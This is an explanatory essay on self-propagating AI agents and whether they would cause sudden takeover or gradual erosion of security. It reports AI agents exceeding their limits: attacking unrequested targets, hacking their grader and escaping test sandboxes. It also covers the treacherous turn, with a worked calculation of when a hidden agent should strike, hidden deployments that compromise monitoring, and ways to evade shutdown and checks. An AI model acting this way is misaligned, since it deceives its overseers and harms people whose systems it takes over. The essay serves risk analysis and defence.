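# Self-Propagating AI Agents: Slow Erosion of Security or Sudden Takeover

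## What self-propagating AI agents are, and what "gradual" and "sudden" mean

A self-propagating AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide its actions and can set up working copies of itself on other computers or accounts without human help. Such programs already work in laboratories, within limits. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models small enough to run on cheap household electronics may be only months away from spreading by themselves.

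People who take this prospect seriously disagree about what the danger would look like. Some picture many computers lost within hours or days, while others picture a slow decay of security that nobody reverses. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the words "gradual" and "sudden", which can describe changes in the number of machines lost, the damage, or the chances of repair. The same event can be gradual by one of these measures and sudden by another.

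### Models, agents, worms and botnets

A language model is stored on disk as a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values. During inference, which means running the model, a computer takes in text and uses the weights to calculate an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a copy of the file works just like the original. The main requirement is memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte and one with 9 billion about 18 gigabytes, though engineers can shrink either by storing each weight less precisely.

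Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text and get text back. Others publish the weights. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall it or switch it off.

A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it (the harness, or framework) carries out the commands in that text, for example on a command line or in a browser, and feeds the results back in. This loop repeats, so if a command fails, the model receives the error message as part of its next input and can output a different command.

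The rest of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself; a botnet is a large set of compromised machines that can act together on command. Botnets tend to live on neglected devices. The Korea Times, in *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), mentions Android TV boxes, smart appliances and security cameras, which criminals use to send spam, plant other malware or flood a company with bogus traffic. The operators of Mirai, a botnet of this sort, tried a flood in 2016. They were after Sony's PlayStation Network but also hit Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system, and so Amazon, Reddit and Twitter went dark for many users in the United States and parts of Europe, as Engadget recounted in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

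An AI model might help a self-propagating program cope with unfamiliar machines. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, told Engadget that Mirai already ran on many kinds of chip, but that each new kind required some work from a person, at minimum recompiling the code. An agent could take over that work. Bailey accepts that this is possible, but doubts that Anthropic has yet demonstrated it "in a compelling way".

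### What an agent needs in order to spread

In 2023 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the subject its usual name, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). METR's 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, describes ARA as the abilities an agent needs to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new difficulties. In Anthropic's experiments, as Digital Trends reported in *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, instances of a small model succeeded more often after reading notes left by earlier instances, so successive copies can adapt without anyone retraining the model.

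To replicate, an agent must do five things. It must find a target, meaning a machine or account it can reach. It must get in through a software flaw, a default password or a stolen login. It must obtain computing power, because a copy can't operate unless it can run a model or reach one elsewhere. It must start a working copy by moving the files, installing their dependencies, launching the program and checking that it responds. Finally, the copy must survive events that could remove it, such as a reboot or a provider closing an account.

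In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research tested this chain on test machines, up to the creation of a working copy. The agent found and exploited a flaw in a web application, extracted login details, and set up an inference server on the compromised machine with a copy of its own harness and prompt. Many attempts failed, but a copy that worked could repeat the process against another target.

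Other researchers divide the process into different steps. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), distinguishes obtaining model weights, replicating onto compute (computing power), obtaining resources such as money, and persistence. This list starts earlier than a worm's would because it allows for a model whose weights must first be copied from a developer's guarded servers. With an open-weight model, that step is only a download. The list can also apply to agents that never break into anything. METR pointed out that an agent could buy computers at retail, or sign contracts for computing capacity through a shell company.

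AISI cautions that a model that fails some of the component tasks in its tests probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes them all may still fail at the whole, because errors compound. The same caution applies to any such list. For example, an agent that succeeds at each of the five steps 80% of the time, with one try at each, completes the sequence about a third of the time. Zhou and Freeman saw something similar in models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

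### Four kinds of replicator

Replicators differ in what they copy, and that largely decides who can stop them.

A weight-based replicator runs its model on the machines it takes over, either carrying the weights with it or downloading them again from a public site on each new machine. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, described a prototype of this kind by researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. It compromised computers and ran its model on their graphics processors to work out how to infect more. Such an agent needs no account with anyone, but it does need suitable hardware. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* that models small enough for cheap devices cannot yet complete the sequence reliably, and the models that can are too large to fit. Splitting one model across several devices helps with memory but makes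 it much slower. Fifteen TV boxes that Anthropic networked together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or perhaps a sentence a minute.

No company can switch off a weight-based replicator centrally, so defenders would have to catch it on the network. TechRadar, in *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, reports that they can look for transfers of many gigabytes to a newly infected device and for traffic between machines that do not normally communicate. It also describes a quarantine, modelled on the clean-up after Mirai, that lets infected customers open only approved sites and redirects their other requests to a page of cleaning instructions.

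An API-based replicator copies only its own small files and uses a commercial model for its reasoning, through stolen or bought accounts. It can therefore run on almost any machine with an internet connection and still use the strongest models for sale. Its main weakness is its dependence on those accounts. The provider's servers process every decision, so the company can notice the pattern and block the account, and somebody has to pay the bill. The more accounts the agent has in reserve, the less a block disrupts it.

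Some agents consist of little more than a few text files, which set out the agent's personality, working rules and memory. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that drew a lot of interest in early 2026, loads these files each time it starts, and anyone can download it. The 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the files that make one such agent unique take up around 50 kilobytes, compared with roughly a terabyte for the weights of a large model. In the essay's minimal example, which is harmless, a woman tells her agent to copy itself onto a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent logs in to the hosting company with her details, creates the server, copies the files across and starts the new agent.

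Such an agent overlaps with the API-based kind when a commercial model supplies its reasoning. But it depends on that model only loosely, because the same files can run on another company's model or an open-weight one. The essay lists four ways to intervene: the host can shut down the server, the model provider can refuse the requests, financial firms can freeze the money, and security researchers can find flaws in the framework. These work well enough against an agent on an ordinary commercial host, but may hardly work against one with a decentralised host, an open-weight model and a supply of cryptocurrency. Because a copy can differ from its parent by one edited line, the essay also predicts a kind of natural selection, in which the versions that spread best become the common ones.

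A prompt worm is text that makes one AI agent pass the same text to another. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text, and may treat the message as an instruction. An earlier prompt worm, Morris II, spread between email assistants in a simplified test setting. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed, on an isolated network of OpenClaw agents, that a single message could be saved in an agent's settings, take effect again at every restart and spread to other agents. The attacker didn't need model weights, credentials or access to the server. The victim's own agent did the reasoning, and the victim paid for it.

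A prompt worm converts existing agents rather than installing new ones, so it can spread only where agents are already present. It loses some of its effect when a model rewords the text, which Zhang and colleagues blamed for most of the weakening in chains of up to five hops. In their tests, OpenClaw's built-in sandbox setting, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the infection completely. Hardly any of the public configurations they surveyed used effective controls of this sort.

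Real cases will probably combine these types. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expected most observed systems to mix weights, characters and frameworks. For instance, an agent could start on a stolen account and switch to running its own weights once it found a good enough machine. The provider could then no longer stop it by blocking the account.

### Gradual or sudden, by which measure

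Compromised systems are the simplest thing to count. Their number depends on the doubling time, which is how long the number of working copies or compromised machines takes to double, and on the removal rate, which is the share that defenders clean, patch or cut off in a given time. Harm, such as stolen money, service outages and injuries, is a separate quantity. So is the defenders' ability to recover, which means whether they can still return systems to a state they trust and how long that takes.

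Suppose an agent takes over one TV box on 1 January, and its copies then double every ten days but do nothing else. By the end of May there are about 33,000 copies, and nobody has complained because the televisions still work. At nine in the morning on 1 June, all 33,000 send traffic to the company that handles card payments for a small country, and shops there cannot take cards until evening. The number of compromised boxes grew for five months, long enough for anyone looking to notice, but the harm went from nothing to a national outage in minutes. The payment company recovers the same day, while the boxes, whose maker stopped issuing updates years ago, are still infected at Christmas.

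Conversely, a prompt worm might spread through thousands of agents in an afternoon and do their owners no harm beyond some wasted computing.

Sudden compromise means the loss of control over very many systems, or a few critical ones, in less time than defenders need to respond. Gradual erosion means a lasting decline in the security of many systems, in which each loss is small and repair does not keep up. Both definitions compare the speed of the attack with that of the defence, so neither sets a fixed number of hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a small weight-based replicator to have a doubling time of days, which is slow for a bank that patches overnight but fast for a household that has never updated its smart appliances.

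### Directed agents and rogue agents

An agent can spread by itself and still be under human control, even when people do little of the work. A group of criminals controlled Mirai. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, hackers whom the company linked to China used its Claude model to target some 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in at a few key moments, according to *ШІ практично самостійно провів найбільшу кібератаку у світі*, an article on the Ukrainian news site ITnews.

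A rogue agent acts outside the control of any person or organisation, but it is not always clear whether an agent is rogue. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. People had set the task, but nobody had chosen the victims. An agent can also become rogue later, if its operator loses interest or goes to prison and its copies keep running.

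A directed agent is controlled by someone whom the police can arrest, and who may hold back an attack out of greed or fear. A rogue agent has no such person behind it, so defenders can act only against the machines, accounts and networks it uses.

### Four views of the danger

People who fear a sudden compromise think agents could take over very many systems before defenders react. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of AI hijacking "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", The Korea Times reported. In the gradual-erosion view, self-replicating agents persist on poorly maintained devices and weaken security faster than anyone restores it. They would then be "here to stay", a phrase of Anthropic's that CBS News quoted in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. A third view expects a slow, largely unnoticed build-up to some threshold,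 after which control fails all at once. A fourth focuses on human attackers and holds that AI will mainly make their attacks faster and cheaper, changing what Bailey called "the economics between attackers and defenders".

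## The case for a sudden, large-scale compromise

The best-known forecast of a sudden compromise comes from Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He worries that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it through a lasting botnet. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

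Amodei's reasoning starts from an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. He points out that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little economic damage, but he then considers a later swarm that is much more capable and just as misaligned, meaning just as ready to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Amodei expects capabilities to grow quickly because AI is doing more of the work of building the next AI, and he dates a sharp acceleration to around the summer of 2026.

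The forecast therefore holds only if capabilities keep accelerating, developers make little progress in shaping the agents' aims, and somebody runs a large swarm with too few safeguards. Amodei wrote the essay to prevent this outcome. He asks AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI's role in building its successors.

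The forecast is that such a swarm might exist in 6 to 12 months. It doesn't estimate how long the takeover itself would take, so it is equally consistent with a botnet assembled over half a year and one assembled in an afternoon.

Several security specialists were unimpressed. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reports that Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown the route from concept to reality. Sabin adds that OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety classifiers, which block dangerous activity, for the test. Notch has a point, but people who fear a sudden compromise have argued for parts of that route, and we can put those parts together to see what each one needs.

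### Agents that nobody could shut down

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, worries mainly about losing the ability to shut an AI down. After Palisade's replication experiment, he told The Guardian that we are fast approaching the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Such an AI could copy its weights from its developer's servers to thousands of computers around the world. That would be a fairly small botnet, but Ladish's claim could still hold if at least one working copy survives every clean-up and starts spreading again.

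Governments might build the agent that causes a sudden, large-scale compromise. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) use the term MAICAs for AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations on their own. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed one. But using a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to the final mission, they conclude that AI tools could already handle the first six stages independently or nearly so. They found the tools still weakest at the last stage, where the agent must decide for itself how to achieve its goal.

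Dubber and Lazar argue that states would probably aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services is a strong means of coercion. A small state might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates even after an enemy has cut off the government. Each state has a reason to deploy its agent before it has finished testing, because it fears that its rivals will deploy theirs first. If a state then lost control of its agent, the agent would already be equipped to attack power stations.

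Once the copies had spread, they could maintain themselves as a network. If defenders removed some machines, the others would reroute their work and plant new copies elsewhere. But Dubber and Lazar expect a rogue military agent to appear as "a persistent, low-visibility presence" rather than as a single dramatic event. Their paper better supports the claim that an agent could suddenly cut the power, at a moment it chose, than the claim that it could spread suddenly.

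Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself, goes further than any of them. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high" and saw meaningful risk even within 6 to 12 months. He means a takeover in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and a person has as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military, which goes far beyond a botnet. In his reading, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. He acknowledges that any number is somebody's opinion, because he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events to work from.

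### Exponential growth

If the number of copies doubles every T days, one copy becomes 2^(t/T) copies after t days. Twenty doublings turn one copy into about a million. At one doubling an hour this takes 20 hours, and at one every three days it takes two months.

Even the slower agent's spread would seem sudden towards the end. With a three-day doubling time, it would go from 1 per cent of vulnerable machines to all of them in about 20 days if it kept up its pace. Real outbreaks slow down somewhat as they run out of new targets.

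This kind of growth can start only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before defenders remove it, and if many vulnerable machines are within reach. To outrun defenders who respond within a day or two, the copies must double in number within hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for a small model on household devices.

People who fear a takeover within hours must therefore be imagining a stronger agent, which at present usually means a larger model. Fewer machines can run a larger model, and copying it to each one is easy to notice. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told The Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would make a lot of noise. An agent could avoid the transfer by calling a commercial model, but the provider could then cut it off.

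Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that a swarm of agents needs constant access to models and computing power, while the operator of an ordinary botnet hijacks devices and pays almost nothing to keep them. Lee called the swarm's dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

### Data-centre hardware

Lee assumes that attackers who use open models will pay for their computing power. An agent that stole it would not be limited by this cost, which is why Zhou and Freeman call data-centre GPUs, the processors that run large models, a clear, high-value target. Geo News (2026) reported that Anthropic also suggested small models that start on cheap devices might find ways to reach such processors.

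A copy on a good GPU could run faster, or run a larger model, and so would probably break into its next target sooner. The doubling time would therefore shrink as the agent spread. If the first doubling took three days and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, twenty doublings would take about 26 days instead of 60.

The agent would have to get into places that professionals monitor, then use expensive hardware heavily without the owner noticing the load. Dubber and Lazar suggest easier targets, such as idle GPU clusters and neglected cryptocurrency farms, but it is unclear whether there are enough of these to matter. Moving into data centres would also make the agent easier to find and shut down, because a data centre has a single address, owner and power supply, while a hundred thousand TV boxes are spread across as many homes.

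### Human response times

An owner who knows that a rogue agent is running on their machines can switch them off, but governments may find this much harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They would also have to find the right machines, and backup generators might keep these running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. The paper considers a fairly favourable case, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that officials can identify. Copies scattered across strangers' computers would be harder to stop.

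Companies can also be slow to detect what their agents are doing. OpenAI detected unusual activity by its agents on 19 July 2026, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

An agent wouldn't have to be brilliant to succeed against defenders like these. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

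The comparison holds only if the defence has to wait for people. Much security software already blocks connections and isolates infected machines at machine speed, without anyone's approval. The agent must also be fast in practice. Anthropic's network of TV boxes is so slow that a security team would outpace it even if the team were late to respond.

### Shared software

Speed and numbers may matter less if the agent can reach many victims through a single supplier. Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each week. If the break-ins are independent, about ten firms suffer one each week, and the chance that all 1,000 do is effectively zero. Now suppose instead that the break-ins come through one shared supplier, which faces the same 1 per cent chance, and that anyone who gets into it gets into every firm. The average is still ten firms a week, but all 1,000 are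 breached together in about one week in a hundred, and none are breached in the other weeks.

Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, a security firm, had this sort of dependence in mind when he told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. It has already helped ordinary worms spread. WannaCry and NotPetya, which Dubber and Lazar cite, were each only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt, yet in 2017 they spread around the world and did more than $14 billion in damage. The damage would still have to be roughly ten times greater to reach Amodei's figure.

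AI can help people find such flaws. Researchers at Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging app WeChat, read private messages and spread to the victim's contacts, all without anyone clicking on anything. Sabin, citing the New York Times, offers the case as evidence that Amodei could be right. It is good evidence that one flaw in a popular app can expose a great many people, but it doesn't show that an agent could find and use such a flaw without the researchers.

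Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, doubts that anyone could take over the whole internet, because it runs on many different networks and technologies. She would rather ask what "take over" means in operational terms. Her objection is strong against Amodei's literal forecast but weaker against the fear behind it, since an agent could stop a country's card payments without controlling its universities. To do that, the agent would need to get into a provider that many others depend on, then use that access to reach the provider's customers or at least interrupt a service they cannot do without.

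Outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase led to speculation that a large-scale compromise by AI had begun. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence could be responsible, but said he was 98 per cent certain the incidents were not cyberattacks. The explanations that followed, as listed by IBTimes UK, were a router installation at the regulator, a software bug at JPMorgan and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. IBTimes UK found no reported evidence of malicious AI.

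### When a hostile agent would act

An agent able to do all this might still wait. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI whose aims conflict with its makers' should behave well while it is weak, because otherwise they would correct it or switch it off. It should act against them only when it expects to win, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Its makers can infer very little from its earlier good behaviour, so the attack comes without warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, has argued along the same lines. In Dubber and Lazar's summary, he starts from the claim that intelligence does not imply benevolence, so a system would pursue its own goals regardless of human welfare unless people had designed it otherwise.

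Waiting has risks for the agent too. Suppose it has a probability p of winning if it acts today and a higher probability q if it acts later, that there is a probability d of somebody finding or replacing it in the meantime, and that failure is final. It should wait if (1 − d) × q is greater than p. With p at 10 per cent, q at 80 per cent and d at 25 per cent, waiting gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it should wait. If d rises to 90 per cent, waiting gives it only an 8 per cent chance, so it does better to act at once, even with a 10 per cent chance. Close monitoring could therefore provoke an early attempt, although defenders would presumably prefer that to a late one.

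The argument holds only if the agent has aims that last beyond its current task, judges its own chances fairly well and hides its intentions from people who can read much of what it writes. If there are thousands of copies, they must all hide their intentions, because one that acts at the wrong time exposes the rest.

So far, agents have not been this patient. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July, when they had no prospect of gaining much. A supporter of Bostrom's argument can fairly reply that people only catch the agents that move too soon. But if early failures can never count against the argument, it is very hard to test.

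The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Platformer, expects the most advanced agents to be capable, within six months, of setting up a hidden deployment inside an AI company. They could then draw later, more capable models into the swarm and compromise the company's monitoring. That would raise q and lower d, making waiting more attractive.

A directed agent could also wait just because its orders called for it. Dubber and Lazar imagine a state that orders its agent to disrupt an election. The agent gets into the electoral commission's network early and does no visible harm. It learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and their backups eight days before the vote.

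### Visibility, patches and adaptation

The features that would make a compromise sudden would also help defenders end it. Thousands of machines that begin probing their neighbours in the same hour are easy to notice, and the first victims will call for help. If every copy entered through the same flaw, a single patch would block that route, and a supplier with a million customers can often send the patch to all of them at once.

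The usual reply is that an AI agent does not depend on one flaw. A conventional worm has only the methods its author gave it, whereas an agent that finds one route closed can look for another. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told reporters he was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices, according to Geo News. There is some evidence that agents can improvise. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. But setting up on an unfamiliar device after getting in is a different task from finding a new way in after a patch, which is often much harder.

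Agents may also prove too brittle to carry out such an attack. Large models still mishandle unusual inputs, and defenders can deliberately feed them misleading ones. Dubber and Lazar answer that a computer network is an easier environment for software than a battlefield, because protocols label each packet of data and leave less to interpret. They admit that this does not eliminate the problem.

Adapting to each target also takes time. An agent that studies each machine and finds a new way in needs far more computing per machine than a worm that repeats one method. The agent could avoid this by collecting several unknown flaws beforehand and using them all at once, but it would then need a long, quiet period of preparation before the attack.

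To answer the objection that a spreading agent would make too much noise to go unnoticed, Dubber and Lazar point to four large breaches, including the 2024 leak at AT&T, in which transfers of hundreds of gigabytes were not detected in time. They add that an agent could spread gradually, installing full copies only on suitable hardware and loaders of a few kilobytes everywhere else. This might well work, but the spread would then be slow, and only the harm would be sudden, when copies that had been in place for months acted together. For the spread itself to be sudden, an agent would need to already know of several unpatched flaws in widely used products and have enough computing power to exploit them all within hours.

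## The case for a slow weakening of defences across many systems

Gradual erosion requires a much less capable agent than a takeover within hours. The agent can be slow and error-prone, as long as it runs on machines that nobody maintains and copies itself slightly faster than people remove the copies.

### Slow agents on neglected devices

According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic thinks self-replicating AI would probably spread slowly, using computing power that is easy to find and poorly secured. Zhou and Freeman don't claim to know what form it will take, and Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them describing three possibilities: a slow, distributed "digital slime mold", a powerful hacking model that breaks into data centres quickly, and a model that cheats people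 out of computing credits.

The Korea Times reports that parts of an AI agent's replication process could take days on low-powered hardware, but the network would still grow if each compromised device infected more than one other on average. For example, if a copy survived for 60 days on average and made a new copy every 40 days, it would leave an average of 1.5 successors, and the population would grow.

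Zhou and Freeman point out that such a network has no central off switch, so somebody would have to clean, disconnect or throw away each device. This may overstate the difficulty. Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that a real AI botnet would probably install a small coordination tool on each machine instead of copying itself whole. The tool would take instructions from elsewhere in the network, and defenders could then look for the machines that send them.

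A model spread across several cheap devices is also fragile. If it needs all 15 of its TV boxes, and each has a 95 per cent chance of staying online all day, the model will run all day less than half the time. Spare boxes would solve this, but each working copy would then need more infections.

The forecast that such agents are near assumes that small models will keep improving at their historical rate. GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, completed the whole replication sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman calculate that at that rate small models will match it by the end of 2026. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,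 called the research an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis.

Martin is right about the present, but the case for gradual erosion doesn't depend on a crisis this year. A delay of six months or even two years would change it little. It would matter more if small models stopped improving before they became reliable enough.

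### Agents that pay their own way

An agent with an income could multiply without breaking into computers. METR's rogue replication scenario, from November 2024, begins when a developer loses control of a model, for example because somebody steals or publishes its weights. Copies of the model then earn money, honestly or by fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. If each copy earns more than it costs to run, the number of copies can grow large.

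Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, reduced the financial question to whether an agent can consistently earn enough to pay for its own computing. If a suitable processor costs a dollar an hour, the agent has to earn a dollar an hour, every hour. An agent that can do this doesn't particularly need exceptional ability at anything else.

METR judged that once such a population had spread its computing across many hidden clusters, authorities could not practically shut it down. If each cluster ran its own security and finances, police who found one might find few clues to the others. Hacker networks have often survived large investigations for similar reasons.

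METR nonetheless gave the threat a lower priority than others. One argument for that ranking is that rogue copies would be a small minority of AI agents. Companies and governments will run millions of agents on purpose, some on very sensitive work. An agent that already has legitimate access to a power company's systems could do more harm than one that sends scam emails from a rented server.

### Selection among copies

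*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that need even less. The files that define them take about a second to upload, and some hosting companies offer free servers that could run them. A human owner might lose interest in such an agent, or leave it logged in to a payment account. If the agent then ran quietly on its own server, it would look like any other web application that sends requests to a language model.

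The main risk described in the essay is the natural selection that would begin once there were many copies. If one version doubles every ten days and an altered version every eight, starting from one copy each, the altered version outnumbers the original by 32 to 1 after 200 days. Nobody has to design this, and the agents need not want anything in a human sense. Chain letters spread in the same way, whether or not they are true.

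Unlike chain letters, these agents can also improve themselves deliberately. An agent could work out why a host had closed its last account and edit its files accordingly. It could also copy useful passages from an unrelated agent, so useful techniques could spread between families of agents.

A commenter on the essay expected self-propagating agents to make many copies of themselves, giving each little money. A parent with enough money for about 500 million tokens of model use could give all of it to one copy, but today's agents are bad at holding on to money, and a thief who tricked that copy would end the lineage. If the parent instead made 100 copies with enough money for 5 million tokens each, the same theft would remove only one, and the other 99 would each still have a chance to start earning.

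The same commenter compared a half-finished clean-up to a half-finished course of antibiotics. Suppose one copy in a hundred happens to evade a certain check, and hosts use the check to remove all the others. The population falls by 99 per cent, but every remaining copy evades the check, and so will most of their descendants. The commenter concluded that defenders should use a measure only if they are reasonably sure it will remove every copy. This seems too strict, because defenders can combine several checks and a smaller population does less harm in the meantime. But the comparison does suggest that defenders should prepare a second measure before using the first.

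Selection does not guarantee that these agents will survive. Many evolutionary lines die out, as eggsyntax, the essay's pseudonymous writer, conceded in the comments. In March 2026 eggsyntax also thought that open-weight models were too weak at long tasks to run such agents well, so the agents would depend on a few commercial providers, who could block them. A commenter expected open-weight models to close that gap within six to nine months. GLM-5.2's results in October suggest that they are at least getting closer, although a simplified test is much easier than surviving for months while people try to remove the agents.

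### How the damage accumulates

These arguments suggest that replicators would persist, but security wouldn't necessarily decline as a result. A TV box with a factory password is insecure whether or not an AI agent is running on it. The Kimwolf botnet, which Cybernews reported on in 2025, included more than 1.8 million Android devices. For security to erode, the agents must make other systems less safe or make repair harder.

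Stolen credentials are probably the simplest way for defences to weaken slowly. An agent on a compromised machine can collect passwords and access keys, which continue to work after someone cleans the machine. A firm that loses ten access keys a month and replaces all its keys every January would have around 120 working stolen keys by the end of December, even if it cleaned every infected computer on the day it found the infection. Its records would list every incident as resolved, although the number of stolen keys that still worked had risen all year.

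In the meantime, the agents can persist on devices that nobody patches. A manufacturer may stop issuing updates years before the owner discards a device, and the owner usually can't write a patch. Until now, rarity has protected some of these devices, because adapting malware to a device with few users was hardly worth a person's time. If an agent can do that work cheaply, they lose that protection. The UK now bans easily guessable default passwords on such products, which should help with new devices but probably does little for those already in people's homes.

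Reinfection can undo a clean-up. A TV box that is reset but keeps its factory password, for example, may be reinfected from the flat next door. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in an operation against Emotet, a large malware network, but it was spreading again within a year, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. People ran Emotet and presumably rebuilt it, whereas a self-propagating agent could recover without them. If a clean-up removes 95 per cent of the copies and the rest double every ten days, the population returns to its old size in about 43 days, or in about 13 if it doubles every three days.

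Agents could also damage trust in the places people get software from. With a developer's stolen login, an agent could slip malicious code into a program that thousands of others install. Something similar has already happened with add-ons for AI agents, and *Personality Self-Replicators* cites ClawHavoc as a major example. The lasting harm comes from how administrators react when they can't be sure that an update is genuine. If they wait and inspect it first, the flaw it was meant to fix stays open in the meantime, but if they install it at once, they risk letting an attacker in.

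Lastly, all this takes up defenders' time, including time spent establishing that nothing happened. After Claude reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model did, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic could do this, but a school or a small clinic could not do anything comparable.

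Even a small excess of work accumulates. A team that can investigate 100 alerts a day and receives 105 will have more than 1,800 waiting after a year. The team will also be later to replace stolen keys and install patches, which gives the agents more time and produces more alerts.

None of these mechanisms is new, and criminals have used most of them for years without AI. Engadget quotes Bailey as saying of AI, "It's not going to do new stuff." The case for erosion therefore depends on agents causing such losses often enough, and for long enough, that defenders, who will also have AI, cannot keep up with repairs.

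### Why nobody raises the alarm

Governments and companies tend to act after a particular incident, and gradual erosion may not cause one. If an agent wastes $20 of electricity and bandwidth in each of 100,000 homes, the total loss is $2 million, but no single household has much reason to complain. The internet provider sees a little extra traffic, and the manufacturer sold the infected device years ago and may no longer exist.

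The loss would also be hard to attribute. A drained account looks like ordinary fraud and an infected camera looks like part of a botnet, so police could record thousands of cases without connecting them. Kimwolf did draw attention, but only because it briefly passed Google on a chart of top websites, Cybernews reports. An agent under pressure to survive would have a reason to avoid that kind of attention.

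Even a dramatic outage may cost any one victim too little to force a change. Sony, the intended victim of the 2016 Mirai attack, estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Engadget. For a large company, absorbing a loss of that size every few years costs less than persuading camera makers worldwide to improve their products.

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that people could potentially stamp out such agents before they have spread far, and that this may become much harder, or impossible, once selection is under way. But the agents would do very little harm in those early months, so officials would struggle to justify an expensive campaign against them.

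### Why a nuisance might stay a nuisance

One objection is that the world already lives with computer viruses, a comparison that *Personality Self-Replicators* also makes. Viruses cause large losses of money, time and trust, but they don't threaten civilisation, and the essay describes agents that copy only text files as unlikely to do so either. In the comments, eggsyntax put the chance that these agents would cause serious harm in 2026 at below 20 per cent, excluding scams that people start.

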